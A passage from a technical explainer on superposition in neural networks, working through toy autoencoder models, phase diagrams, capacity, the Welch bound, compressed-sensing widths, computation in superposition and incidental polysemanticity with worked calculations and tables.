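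None of the three papers connects its results to the shortage of neurons in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Whittington and colleagues cite those models in an appendix, among examples of networks that separate sources without an explicit instruction to do so, and note that Elhage and colleagues also discuss non-negativity. Dorrell and colleagues cite the models once, for the idea that sparse tasks lead linear autoencoders to separate their sources. That summary is odd, because greater sparsity led one of the toy models to fit five sources into two dimensions. *Convex Efficient Coding* does not cite the models.

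## What do toy models of superposition predict for the same shortage?

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues do not penalize activity, and their read-out has a ReLU. When sources are sparse, that ReLU is enough to make sources share neurons, whereas the energy account predicts that a layer with too few neurons will assign each neuron to a single source and drop the remaining sources.

### The model

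The compressed layer is linear: its activity h is the weighted sum of source directions wᵢ introduced earlier, with fewer dimensions than sources. The read-out estimates source i as

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ),

where the bias bᵢ is a constant. This read-out is *tied*, which means that it reads each source along the same direction that the encoder used to write it. Training adjusts the directions and biases to minimise the average of

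Σ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on source i counts. The sources are independent. Each is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

Expanding the inner product shows where errors come from:

wᵢ·h = ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ,

with the sum running over all the other sources. The first term is the signal and the second is interference. If source i has a direction of length one that is perpendicular to all the others, the read-out recovers it exactly with no bias. If the layer drops the source, wᵢ is zero and the bias is the whole estimate, so the best bias is the source's mean.

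For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained the model without the ReLU. There the loss behaves like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)²,

where the second sum covers all pairs of different sources. Representing a source lowers the first sum, but every overlap raises the second, whatever its sign. The linear model therefore keeps the m most important sources and drops the rest, however sparse they are. In one experiment with 20 sources and five dimensions, each source was 0.7 times as important as the one before. The model with the ReLU also kept just the top five when the sources were dense. As they became sparser it began to share dimensions, first among the less important sources and eventually among all of them. A model with 80 sources and 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way.

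The ReLU helps with sparse inputs because often only one source is active, and the ReLU removes any negative interference from that source, as in the three-spoke code. A negative bias can also remove a small positive overlap, but it lowers the active source's reading too.

A non-linear read-out seems to help little unless directions can overlap. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) analyses a related autoencoder that has no biases and uses an odd power, such as a cube, in place of the ReLU. If the directions are not allowed to overlap, its lowest possible loss is of the same order as that of a linear autoencoder.

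### Two sources in one dimension

The earlier example of two independent binary sources is the smallest shortage, and it shows the trade-off exactly. Each source is active with probability p, and the two are stored as h = f₁ − f₂, here with zero biases.

| f₁ and f₂ | Probability | Activity | Read-out | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
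| 0 and 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | p² | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 |

These errors add up to the 2p² given earlier, compared with p for dropping one source and reading it as absent. Sharing produces less error when sources are sparse because it fails only when two sources are active at once, while dropping a source causes an error whenever that source is active.

An affine read-out can't exploit this. When two sources share the dimension, it recovers each with an R² of ½, for a total error of p(1 − p). Dedicating the dimension to one source and guessing the other's mean gives the same total error, so the two options are equally accurate at every level of sparsity.

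A better choice of bias reduces the error from sharing a little further. When the activity is zero, either both sources are active or neither is, and the best guess for each is p²/(p² + (1 − p)²) rather than zero. The tied read-out can produce this guess with a small positive bias and slightly shorter directions. The total error then falls to 2p²(1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which is below p(1 − p) whenever p is below ½. The earlier limit of ⅓ came from comparing a shared code without a bias to a dropped source with one. The better bias makes little difference for sources active one time in twenty.

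The graded sources of Elhage and colleagues behave similarly. If both sources sharing a neuron are active, the read-out underestimates the larger value by the smaller one and reads the smaller one as zero, so the squared error is twice the square of the smaller value. This averages ⅓, which makes the total error of sharing p²/3. Dropping one source gives an error equal to its variance, p/3 − p²/4. With zero biases in the shared code, sharing is better when p is below 4/7. At p = 1/20, sharing's error is about 19 times smaller than dropping's, but at p = 1 it is four times larger.

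The layer therefore either dedicates a dimension to a dense source or drops it, as it would with an affine read-out. When sources are always active, the ReLU has few zeros to restore, so the best read-out is almost affine. The tie from the one-neuron example then returns. Elhage and colleagues found that equally important dense sources took arbitrary directions, because the loss was no lower for a single source than for a mixture. Differences in importance break the tie in the toy model, whereas the penalty on activity breaks it in the energy account.

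In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath exactly solved a model with two graded sources, one dimension and no biases. When both sources were dense and important, the best weights were nearly equal, at about 0.71 each, so the read-out estimated both sources as their average. For sources that are always active, this leaves a total error of 1/12. Dedicating the dimension to one source leaves ⅓ if the read-out has to report the dropped source as zero, but the same 1/12 if a bias supplies its mean. McGrath's "confused feature" phase is therefore partly a result of leaving out the bias.

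### Sparsity against importance

Now let the second source have importance I, while the first has importance 1. Sharing the dimension costs (1 + I)p²/6 for graded sources. If I is below 1, the alternative is to drop the second source, which costs I(p/3 − p²/4). Sharing is better when

p < 4I/(2 + 5I).

For equally important sources, this again gives a limit on p of 4/7. If the second source is a tenth as important as the first, the limit falls to 0.16. At p = 1/20, the layer should share the neuron between both sources unless one is more than about 37 times as important as the other, in which case it should drop the lesser one.

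Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes in a *phase diagram*. They varied the importance of the second source from 0.1 to 10 and the probability that a source is active from 0.01 to 1. For each combination they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The diagram has three regions, in which the second source is dropped, shares the dimension, or has it to itself. A calculation that compared only the three obvious codes gave the same layout. The boundaries are sharp because the best code changes abruptly where the loss curves of two codes cross. In McGrath's exact solution, the best weights can also shift gradually within the region of sharing, which explains a blurred patch in the trained diagram.

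Three sources in two dimensions show why an important source tends to keep a dimension of its own. All three fit if two of them share a dimension, pointing in opposite directions. Sharing adds a loss of p²/6 times the summed importance of the pair, so the loss is lowest when the two least important sources share and the most important one has its own dimension. If the sources are active often enough, dropping the least important one gives a lower loss than forming any pair.

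### Five sources in two dimensions

As sparsity rose, the code in the five-source model described earlier changed from two dedicated dimensions to two opposite pairs, and then to a pentagon. The pairs use only negative overlaps, but the pentagon also has positive ones. Its neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, so each active source also raises the readings of its two neighbours.

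A negative bias can cancel these false readings. For binary sources, a bias of −0.447 works with directions whose squared length is 1.447. An active source then reads 1.447 − 0.447 = 1, each neighbour reads 0.447 − 0.447 = 0, and the other two readings are negative, so the ReLU sets them to 0. The read-out is therefore exact whenever at most one of the five sources is active. If two neighbours are active, both read 1.447 instead of 1. If two sources that are not neighbours are active, both read 0, and the inactive source between them reads 0.447.

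Summing these errors over all 32 patterns gives the total error for five equally important binary sources. In the table, the output for each dropped source is its mean, and the pairs have no bias.

| Probability active | Two dedicated, three dropped | Two opposite pairs, one dropped | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

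The pentagon has the largest error at p = 0.3 and the smallest at p = 0.05. Its errors come only from coincidences, but five sources that all overlap can coincide in more ways than sources that overlap only within two separate pairs.

Elhage and colleagues also started from a pentagon of five equally important sources with p = 0.05 and changed how often one of them was active. The other directions moved away from that source's direction as it became more frequent and closer to it as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best code dropped it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs.

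A layer can drop some sources even when they are all alike. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same model with 10,000 equally important sources and found that narrow layers left many out but always kept more sources than they had dimensions.

### Fractions of a dimension

To describe how much room a source gets, Scherlis and colleagues define its *capacity* as

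Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes source i itself. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name of dimensionality. It is 1 for a source whose direction is perpendicular to all the others, ½ for each member of an opposite pair, and 0 for a dropped source. In a pentagon, the squared cosines with the four other directions add up to 1.5, so each source has a capacity of 1/2.5, or 2/5. The capacities of all the sources add up to at most m.

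When Elhage and colleagues trained a model with 400 identical sources and 30 dimensions, the capacities clustered at a few fractions. Besides opposite pairs and pentagons, the sources formed triangles (⅔), tetrahedra (¾) and groups of eight in three dimensions (⅜). The average capacity over a whole model stayed at ½ across a wide range of sparsity because opposite pairs work so well. Larger arrangements often split into smaller ones in perpendicular subspaces. For example, five sources in three dimensions formed a triangle and an opposite pair, with capacities of ⅔ and ½ per source, instead of taking ⅗ each. Sources in different subspaces can't interfere with each other, which limits how many errors can add up in one reading.

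Part of this structure follows from geometry alone. Scherlis and colleagues proved that when the capacities add up to the full m, the directions split into perpendicular blocks, and within each block they are spread evenly over all dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) derives the same structure from the eigenvalues of the weights and uses it to classify the shapes found in the toy models. These results describe a layer that uses all its capacity, but the loss determines which blocks form.

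Whether a source can be confined to one neuron depends on the size of its block. The axes of this compressed layer are arbitrary, but a rotation can place each opposite pair along one axis. Each neuron then carries two sources, and neither uses any other neuron. No rotation does this for a large block, where each source is spread over many neurons that it shares with many other sources.

### The kurtosis threshold

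Scherlis and colleagues also solved a model in which the exact optimum is known. Its sources have mean zero and variance one, and the network has to compute a single number, the sum of vᵢfᵢ² over all sources, where vᵢ is the importance of source i. It has m neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the sources, and it adds up their outputs. The expected loss is

(k − 1) Σ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

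where the second sum again covers all ordered pairs of different sources. Here k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a source divided by its squared variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. (Excess kurtosis, used earlier for the outliers in language models, subtracts this 3.)

The first sum penalizes giving a source the wrong strength, and the second penalizes interference. Sparse sources have high kurtosis because they are usually near their average and occasionally far from it. The wrong strength then incurs a large penalty on those rare inputs, while the penalty for interference stays the same.

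With two equally important sources (vᵢ = 1 for both) and one neuron, dedicating the neuron to one source gives a loss of k − 1. If the two share it equally, the best squared weight for each is (k − 1)/(k + 1), and the loss is 4(k − 1)/(k + 1). Sharing gives a lower loss exactly when k is above 3.

A uniform source has a kurtosis of 1.8. Dedicating the neuron to one source gives a loss of 0.80 and sharing it gives 1.14, so one source gets the neuron and the other is dropped. A binary source that is on with probability p has a kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, measured from its mean. At p = 1/20 this is about 18, and the loss is 3.6 for sharing and 17 for dedicating. Sharing becomes the better choice when p falls below 0.21. If a source is nonzero with probability p and uniform around zero when nonzero, its kurtosis is 1.8/p, and sharing becomes better below p = 0.6.

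For more sources, Scherlis and colleagues compare how much a little extra capacity for each source would lower the loss. Above the threshold, returns diminish, so the first half of a dimension lowers the loss more than the second half. The best allocation then equalizes the benefit of extra capacity across all the sources that share. A very important source can reach a whole dimension while extra capacity for it would still lower the loss more than extra capacity for any other source. Since no source can use more than one dimension, it stops there, perpendicular to everything else. A source gets no capacity if it matters so little that even a small amount would lower the loss less than giving that amount to the sources that share. At a kurtosis below 3, returns increase, so splitting a dimension is wasteful and the m most important sources get one each.

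With one neuron and two sources, the neuron represents only the more important source once that source is at least (k − 1)/2 times as important as the other, or about 8.5 times for binary sources with p = 1/20. This is because the benefit to the loss from adding a little of the less important source depends on that source's importance, but the interference grows with the strength of the source already there. With d sources and m dimensions, if all but one source are equally important, a source that is (d − 1)/(m − 1) times as important as the rest always gets its own dimension, however sparse the sources are. For six sources in three dimensions, that ratio is 2.5.

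### How far the predictions depend on the model

The rule that important sources keep their own dimension holds less reliably in the model of Elhage and colleagues. When Scherlis and colleagues trained that model with six sources in three dimensions, a source could share its dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. This did not happen with six sources in five dimensions.

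Opposite pairs probably explain the difference. In three dimensions, three pairs hold all six sources, and their loss falls as p². Giving one source its own dimension would force the other five into two dimensions, where the layer must either drop one or form a pentagon. Dropping a source adds a loss proportional to p. So does a pentagon of graded sources, because its negative biases distort the readings even when only one source is active. For small p, the important source therefore has to be roughly 1/p times as important as the others before giving it its own dimension reduces the total loss. With five dimensions, the important source can have its own, and the other five fit into the remaining four with only one opposite pair.

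The squared-neuron model puts all its sharing sources into one large block, while the model of Elhage and colleagues tends to form many small blocks. Changing the non-linearity to a square or to GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, also moves the boundaries in the phase diagrams. In all versions, dense sources are either represented separately or dropped and sparse sources can share, so this pattern looks much more reliable than any particular shape or threshold.

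Another limit is that the phase diagrams mostly show the codes that training found, and training often misses the best code. Shi and colleagues note that the diagrams do not compare the best possible shared code with the best possible code without overlap, and that the accompanying calculations cover only selected candidates. Elhage and colleagues report that gradient descent has trouble moving between geometric arrangements, and that two-dimensional layers were especially hard to train. To get clean results, they had to fit each model several times and keep the one with the lowest loss. McGrath found settings where the loss has two separate minima, and far fewer starting points can lead to the better one than to the worse one.

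### Correlated sources

For two binary sources stored in opposite directions without a bias, the total error is twice the probability that both are active, whether or not they are independent. A single dimension therefore carries both perfectly if they never occur together, but if they always do, its activity is always zero and carries no information about either.

Moderate correlation is enough to change the best code. Suppose each of two sources is active one time in twenty, and when one is active, the other is also active half the time. Storing them as opposites now gives an error of 0.05, ten times the error for independent sources. Storing only the first source and guessing the second from it gives an error of about 0.037, so opposites are no longer the better code, even though the sources are sparse.

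Elhage and colleagues saw the same tendencies in training. Sources that never occurred together took opposite directions. Sources that always occurred together took perpendicular directions if there was room, even when the layer had fewer dimensions than sources. With two sets of ten such sources in ten dimensions, directions overlapped between the sets but hardly at all within each set.

When there wasn't enough room, sources that occurred together took neighbouring directions or merged. In one experiment, three pairs of such sources had to fit into a plane. Below p = 0.05, all six directions stayed distinct and formed a hexagon. As p increased, the pairs collapsed one at a time, until by about p = 0.25 each pair had a single direction that carried the sum of its two sources. This is the equal mixture that an affine read-out favours for correlated sources when energy use is only weakly penalised.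 Both accounts therefore predict sharing here, and the ReLU is not the reason for it.

Prieto and colleagues studied the change between the two kinds of sharing using twelve sources arranged in a cycle, each most strongly correlated with its neighbours. They trained the same kind of autoencoder with different numbers of dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, the directions formed a circle that followed the correlations, as they did in an autoencoder without a ReLU. With six to ten, the sources formed opposite pairs and the read-out relied on the ReLU. With twelve, every source had its own dimension.

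Weight decay favours the circle. A code that relies on the ReLU to remove interference needs directions of about unit length, so its squared weights add up to roughly the number of sources it represents, while a code that keeps the m strongest patterns of correlation needs a total of only m. In Prieto and colleagues' models of Wikipedia text, clusters of related words faded as the layer grew from 200 to 800 dimensions, but came back when they added weight decay.

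In these text models, an affine read-out recovered the twelve month names with an R² of 0.98, although none of their directions was perpendicular to all the others. The limit on total R² under an affine read-out assumed independent sources, and correlated sources can exceed it because much of their variation is shared. In a model with 800 dimensions and 10,000 words, an affine read-out was enough for the 522 most frequent words, by a threshold of one half, while another 4,073 needed the ReLU.

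Some words depended on both mechanisms. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had R² scores above 0.5 on ordinary passages but close to zero when each word was presented alone. Related words supplied most of the evidence for each name, and the ReLU with a negative bias suppressed false readings in passages about similar subjects that did not contain the name. Prieto and colleagues do not have a complete theory of when each mechanism dominates, and their models only reconstruct lists of words, a much simpler task than a language model's.

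## How many sparse sources can share a given number of neurons?

Every source added to a layer interferes with those already there, which limits how many sources can share its neurons. The limit depends mainly on how many sources are active at once. Guo and colleagues studied it in the toy model with a ReLU read-out. They made all d sources equally important and equally likely to be active, and drew the value of each active source uniformly between 0 and 2. E is the average number of sources active on an input.

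### The width at which a layer keeps every source

With 10,000 sources and E = 50, narrow layers dropped many sources, and wider layers dropped fewer. Layers at or above the *critical width* kept all the sources, with directions of similar length. The number of represented sources per dimension peaked around this width.

The critical width comes from weighing two errors against each other. Dropping a source costs an average squared error of about (4/3)E/d, whatever the width. If the layer represents every source, a simplified version of the approximation that Guo and colleagues use puts the error per source at

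(2/3) × E²/(md) × log(d/E),

where log is the natural logarithm. The two errors are equal at a width of ½E log(d/E). However, each source added to the layer also raises the interference for all the others, which doubles the cost of adding it. The layer therefore keeps every source only above a width of about

E log(d/E).

For 10,000 sources and E = 50, this gives 265 dimensions, but the true width may differ by a constant factor. The simplified version puts that factor at 1 for these source values, but it also implies that a wider spread of values raises the critical width. In training, a wider spread lowered it, which the full approximation predicts when solved numerically. Guo and colleagues do not locate the transition exactly, but the smallest trained models they treat as representing every source have 350 dimensions, or about 29 sources per dimension.

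The formula depends much more on how many sources are active than on how many exist. Doubling E to 100 raises the result from 265 to 461, while doubling the number of sources to 20,000 with E at 50 raises it only to 300.

Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped sources, so it grows in proportion to E and hardly depends on the width. Well above it, the loss comes from interference, growing roughly as E² and falling as 1/m, the same dependence on width that Liu and colleagues report for language models. With 1,000 dimensions, the error of each source is about an eighth of the error from dropping it, according to the formula. Near the critical width, the formula is only rough but gives about half, so a layer can represent a source there and still lose much of its variance.

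Guo and colleagues also tried sources with unequal frequencies. As the layer widened, it represented the frequent sources first and the rare ones last, which raised the critical width. The loss fell, though, because frequent sources had more room and less interference.

### The least possible overlap

Interference depends on how much the sources' directions overlap, and the total overlap has a lower bound. The inner products of d directions, each a unit vector in m dimensions, form a d × d matrix with 1s on the diagonal. Its eigenvalues therefore add up to d, and at most m of them are non-zero. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is at least d²/m, a minimum reached when the m eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the diagonal shows that the squared overlaps between different sources add up to at least d(d − m)/m.

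Dividing by the number of ordered pairs gives the average squared overlap. The largest overlap, ignoring its sign, must be at least the square root of this average:

√((d − m)/(m(d − 1))).

This is the *Welch bound*. For three directions in a plane it equals ½, which the three-spoke code achieves. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions it is 0.030. Random directions typically overlap by about 1/√m, or 0.032 in this case, which is close to the lowest possible average.

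When Guo and colleagues forced all directions to have the same length, the average squared overlap in their trained models reached this minimum. Training could then reduce the loss only by changing how the interference was distributed. The ReLU removes negative interference, so only large positive values cause errors. The trained directions produced fewer of these than random directions would.

Small overlaps between pairs do not guarantee that a read-out can recover several sources at once. The three-spoke code has the smallest overlap possible, yet its directions cancel when all three sources are equally active. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue as the sources. Dark red (one-third red) produces the same activity as salmon (full red, two-thirds green and two-thirds blue), because the two-thirds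 of each source in salmon cancel and leave one-third red. No read-out can therefore tell the two colours apart. If at most two of the three sources can be present, every activity corresponds to exactly one colour.

Directions that are much closer to perpendicular can also cancel. In 1,000 dimensions, 1,001 directions can be arranged symmetrically so that they sum to zero and each pair has an overlap of only −0.001.

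### Reading sources by searching for a sparse explanation

*Compressed sensing* is the study of how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a small number of weighted sums. Here the list contains the source values, and the weighted sums are the neurons' activities. The standard read-out picks the list with the smallest total absolute value among those that would produce the observed activity. With suitable directions, a width of order k log(d/k) is enough for this read-out to recover every pattern of at most k active sources exactly.

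Directions are suitable if every combination of a few of them has nearly the length it would have if they were perpendicular. This property, *restricted isometry*, is stronger than requiring each pair to overlap only slightly. If it holds for combinations of 2k sources, two different patterns of k active sources can't produce the same activity, because the difference between the patterns involves at most 2k sources and therefore produces a nonzero difference in activity. Random directions usually have this property at the stated width.

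Counting patterns gives a rough reason for the formula. Specifying which 50 of 10,000 sources are active takes about 450 bits, and specifying which k of d sources are active takes roughly on the order of k log(d/k) bits. A neuron with eight distinguishable levels of activity carries three bits, so the layer needs at least 150 such neurons. This argument depends on limited precision because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the number of neurons alone would not limit the number of patterns if activity could take any real value with perfect precision. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) states that the exact constant in the compressed-sensing width is not known in general.

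The formula for the critical width has the same form, with E in place of k, but the compressed sensing formula gives the condition for a search to recover every pattern exactly. The critical width is instead the point where representing every source gives a layer with a simple ReLU read-out a lower average loss, even though its readings still contain errors.

### Reading sources in one step

The next layer of a network usually reads a source with a single inner product, perhaps followed by a ReLU. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how wide a layer must be for one linear map to recover every pattern of at most k active sources. They allowed source values between −1 and 1 and required each reading to be within a fixed error ε of the true value. A width of order k² log d is enough, and a width of order (k²/log k) log(d/k) is necessary.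 Doubling the number of active sources therefore requires roughly four times the width, while the sparse search requires about twice the width.

The k² arises because the interference terms from k active sources can all have the same sign. To keep their total below ε, each overlap has to be below ε/k, and random directions achieve this once m is about k² log(d)/ε².

Proving that no other design avoids this is harder, because the read-out directions can differ from the encoder's. Two sources can have strongly overlapping directions and still be read perfectly, as long as each read-out direction is perpendicular to the other source's direction. Garg and colleagues therefore study the matrix of responses of every read-out direction to every source. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most m. If m is too small, the matrix must have a large off-diagonal entry, and so must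 the submatrix for every large subset of the sources. Interfering pairs are then so common that some source has at least 2k strong interferers. At least k of these have the same sign, and activating them together pushes that source's reading beyond the allowed error.

Adding a bias and a ReLU does not avoid this limit. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for a read-out that only has to detect whether each source is on or off. An increasing function such as the ReLU can't reverse the order of two readings, so it can't separate on from off where a simple threshold fails.

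Ivanitskiy and colleagues study an arrangement of 50 directions in 25 dimensions where every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7, the smallest size the Welch bound allows. With three binary sources active, the readout is at most 3/7 for an inactive source and at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7 for an active one, so a threshold between these values always separates them. With four active, the readout can be 4/7 for either an inactive source or an active one (1 − 3/7), so no threshold works for every pattern. But in an example with six active sources, a threshold of 6/7 still identified all six because the interference was below its worst case.

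For most patterns, positive and negative interference partly cancel, so the total grows as √k instead of k. With 1,000 neurons and k = 50 active sources, random directions give a typical total of √(50/1,000), or 0.22. If all 50 overlaps had their typical size and the same sign, the total would be 1.6.

*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that with random directions, a width of order k log d is enough for one linear map to read a given set of active sources with high probability. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the same order for a ReLU read-out when binary sources are active at random and the directions are evenly spread with small overlaps. The factor of k² therefore comes from requiring one step to handle every possible pattern. The table compares the widths for a million sources with ten active, omitting constants.

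| Read-out | What it must recover | Order of the width | Value for d = 1,000,000 and k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse search | Every pattern, exactly | k log(d/k) | 115 |
| One linear map | Every pattern, within a fixed error | Between (k²/log k) log(d/k) and k² log d | 500 to 1,400 |
| One linear map with random directions | A given pattern, with high probability | k log d | 140 |

The constants can be large. For 50 active sources out of 10,000, a layer with about 5,800 neurons is enough for Vompa's bound to guarantee, with 99% probability, that all 10,000 readings are within ½ of the truth. This is about twenty times the 265 neurons given by the formula for the critical width, partly because every reading has to be close. The probability also covers the random choice of directions, so the bound does not guarantee anything about a particular trained layer.

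A layer trained on typical text mainly has to handle typical patterns, which favours the smaller widths. Unusual combinations may still matter, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas in July", which a read-out can't recover by relying on the words that usually accompany Christmas. A network can also use several layers to do more than a one-step read-out, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative methods of sparse recovery.

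### Computing with shared neurons

Layers also have to compute new sources from stored ones. For example, a layer might combine "the text is in French" and "the text mentions a dog" into a source that is on only when both are on. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study networks that compute such pairwise ANDs, where the inputs share neurons and so do the outputs. They prove that m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m outputs. By contrast, m neurons can store a number of sources that grows exponentially with m, if only a fixed number are active at once.

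The proof counts how much information the weights must hold. A network of fixed design must be able to compute any ordered list of d′ ANDs, and only its weights determine which list it computes. Even a fixed set of ANDs can be ordered in d′! ways, so the weights must hold about d′ log d′ bits. A fixed number of layers with m neurons each has on the order of m² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m² must be at least of order d′ log d′. The same limit holds, up to constants, if the network may be wrong on a fraction of the inputs. For 1,000 neurons, the limit is about 145,000 outputs, before multiplying by an unknown constant.

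Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches this limit, with on the order of √d′ log d′ neurons. When at most two inputs are active, it computes every output exactly, and such networks can be chained without errors building up. If each input affects only a few outputs, the construction assigns each output a group of neurons, lets the groups overlap, and sends each input to the groups of the outputs that depend on it. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the number of neurons required by a factor that includes k2ᵏ, which is about 10,000 when k = 10.

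*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction that seems to break the limit. It computes the ANDs of all pairs of d sources with about d^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million sources, it computes 500 billion ANDs with m = 10,000 neurons, while the limit of m²/log m is only about 11 million.

In the simplest version, each neuron receives a random subset of the sources and has a bias of −1, so it stays silent unless at least two of its sources are active. A read-out detects whether a pair of sources is active by averaging the neurons connected to both. Other active sources sometimes set off the same neurons, but these false signals have little effect on the average if few sources are active.

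Shi and colleagues explain that the two results are compatible because the set of all pairs is fixed in advance, so the weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute or in what order. Adler and Shavit's bound therefore applies to a network design that must be able to learn any function in a large family. A single regular function may need far fewer neurons, though a fair comparison would also have to count the weights of the read-out that picks out each pair. A layer that has to learn many arbitrary combinations of shared sources runs out of weights long before it runs out of room for directions.

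Interference also accumulates when one layer's output becomes the next layer's input. Hänni and colleagues alternate computing layers with layers that push each value back towards 0 or 1. They conclude that a deep network of width m can then imitate logical circuits about m^1.5 wide. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) notes that Adler and Shavit reach a circuit width of nearly m² by thresholding after each stage.

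How errors are counted also matters. A layer that computes a million outputs and gets exactly one wrong on every input has an average error rate of one in a million, but it never produces a fully correct result. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) describes a layer with an expected error fraction below 10⁻²¹ that still fails on most inputs. It also warns that having far fewer neurons than sources does not prove that a layer computes in superposition, because several other mechanisms are consistent with having so few neurons.

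Training may not find weights like the ones in these constructions. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) tested this with 100 sparse sources and 50 neurons. The network had to output the positive part of every source. With squared error, it learned half of the sources perfectly and ignored the rest. With errors raised to the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well. Shi and colleagues report that each source then used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve sources. The fourth power favours spreading errors out, because one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as sixteen errors of ½, compared with four under squared error.

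The result for squared error follows from the limit on affine read-outs. The network adds up its neurons' activities without a further ReLU, so its outputs span at most 50 dimensions. If the sources are independent and equally variable, no such network can have a lower squared error than one that computes 50 sources exactly and outputs the average value of each of the other 50. An earlier version of the experiment seemed to show an advantage from sharing under squared error, but Shi and colleagues report that the advantage disappeared when researchers removed a linear mixing of the sources from the task.

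A ReLU after the read-out changes the outcome. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with fewer neurons than sources to output the absolute value of each source, with a ReLU on every output. When the sources were sparse, they shared neurons. Shi and colleagues describe one pattern in which a neuron that serves one source also excites an unrelated output. A second neuron inhibits that output more than enough to cancel this excitation, and the final ReLU sets the negative remainder to zero.

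## Do sparse sources share neurons even when there are enough?

The toy models combine sparse sources with too few neurons, so they can't show the effect of sparsity alone. With enough neurons, sharing has no advantage for independent sparse sources under either account. In the toy model, storing two binary sources in opposite directions adds an error of 2p², while storing them in perpendicular directions adds none. The energy account also favours separate neurons. But in both accounts the advantage of not sharing shrinks as sources become sparser, and a small advantage may not determine which code training finds.

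### The energy cost of sharing

Dorrell and colleagues' objective implies that mixing two sparse binary sources raises the energy by a fraction p, although they do not work out this case. The penalty is 50% at p = 0.5, 5% at p = 1/20, as calculated earlier, and only 1% at p = 0.01. The extra energy comes entirely from inputs where both sources are active, because a mixed neuron with activity f₁ + f₂ then has a squared activity of 4, while two dedicated neurons have 1 each.

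If the sources are equally frequent but not independent, the fraction is the probability that one is active when the other is. It is zero for sources that are never active together. If two sources are each active 1% of the time, and half of each source's active time overlaps with the other's, the fraction is 50%. So the energy penalty depends on how often sources coincide, and rarity reduces it only because rare independent sources seldom coincide.

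This applies to a neuron that responds to both sources with the same sign. A neuron that carries f₁ − f₂ needs a constant of 1 to keep its activity from going negative, and it incurs a penalty for that constant even when neither source is active.

| Probability active | Two dedicated neurons | One neuron, same sign | One neuron, opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.18 |
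| 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.0202 | 1.02 |

At p = 0.01, mixing with opposite signs uses 51 times as much energy as two dedicated neurons. Sparsity greatly increases the energy this kind of mixing uses relative to dedicated neurons, at least when the encoding is affine.

As before, a fair comparison needs a code that carries both sources. Suppose three neurons carry f₁, f₂ and f₁ + f₂, all divided by √2 so that each source's direction has length one. This code uses only p/2 more energy than two dedicated neurons, but the two directions overlap, so the squared weights of an exact affine read-out must be a third larger. Sparse sources therefore get separate neurons mostly because sharing requires larger read-out weights.

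### Two sources on one neuron by chance

The best code may still differ from the one that training reaches. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show that neurons can come to respond to several sources even when there are plenty of neurons, because of the random weights that training starts from. They call this *incidental polysemanticity*. (The term is easy to confuse with the "incidental interference" of Ivanov and colleagues, who use it for rarely coinciding sources that share dimensions to save room.)

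In a forum post with a preliminary version of the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, the model is the toy autoencoder without biases. It has at least as many neurons as sources and is trained with a penalty on absolute activity. Every training input has exactly one active source. At the start of training, each source has small random weights on all the neurons.

During training, the reconstruction error makes each of a source's weights grow in proportion to the weight's size, as long as the source's direction is shorter than one. The penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. Weights above γ/(1 − ‖w‖²) therefore grow and weights below it shrink to zero, where γ is the strength of the penalty and ‖w‖ is the length of the direction. This threshold rises as the length approaches one, until only one weight is left. This takes a training time of order 1/γ, and the surviving weight is usually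 the one that started out largest.

Two sources have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. What happens next depends on the signs of these weights:

- If the signs are the same, each source produces a false reading of the other. Training shrinks both weights until at least one reaches zero, and that source has to use a different neuron.
- If the signs are opposite, the false readings are negative and the ReLU on the output removes them. The reconstruction is perfect, so nothing pushes the sources apart.

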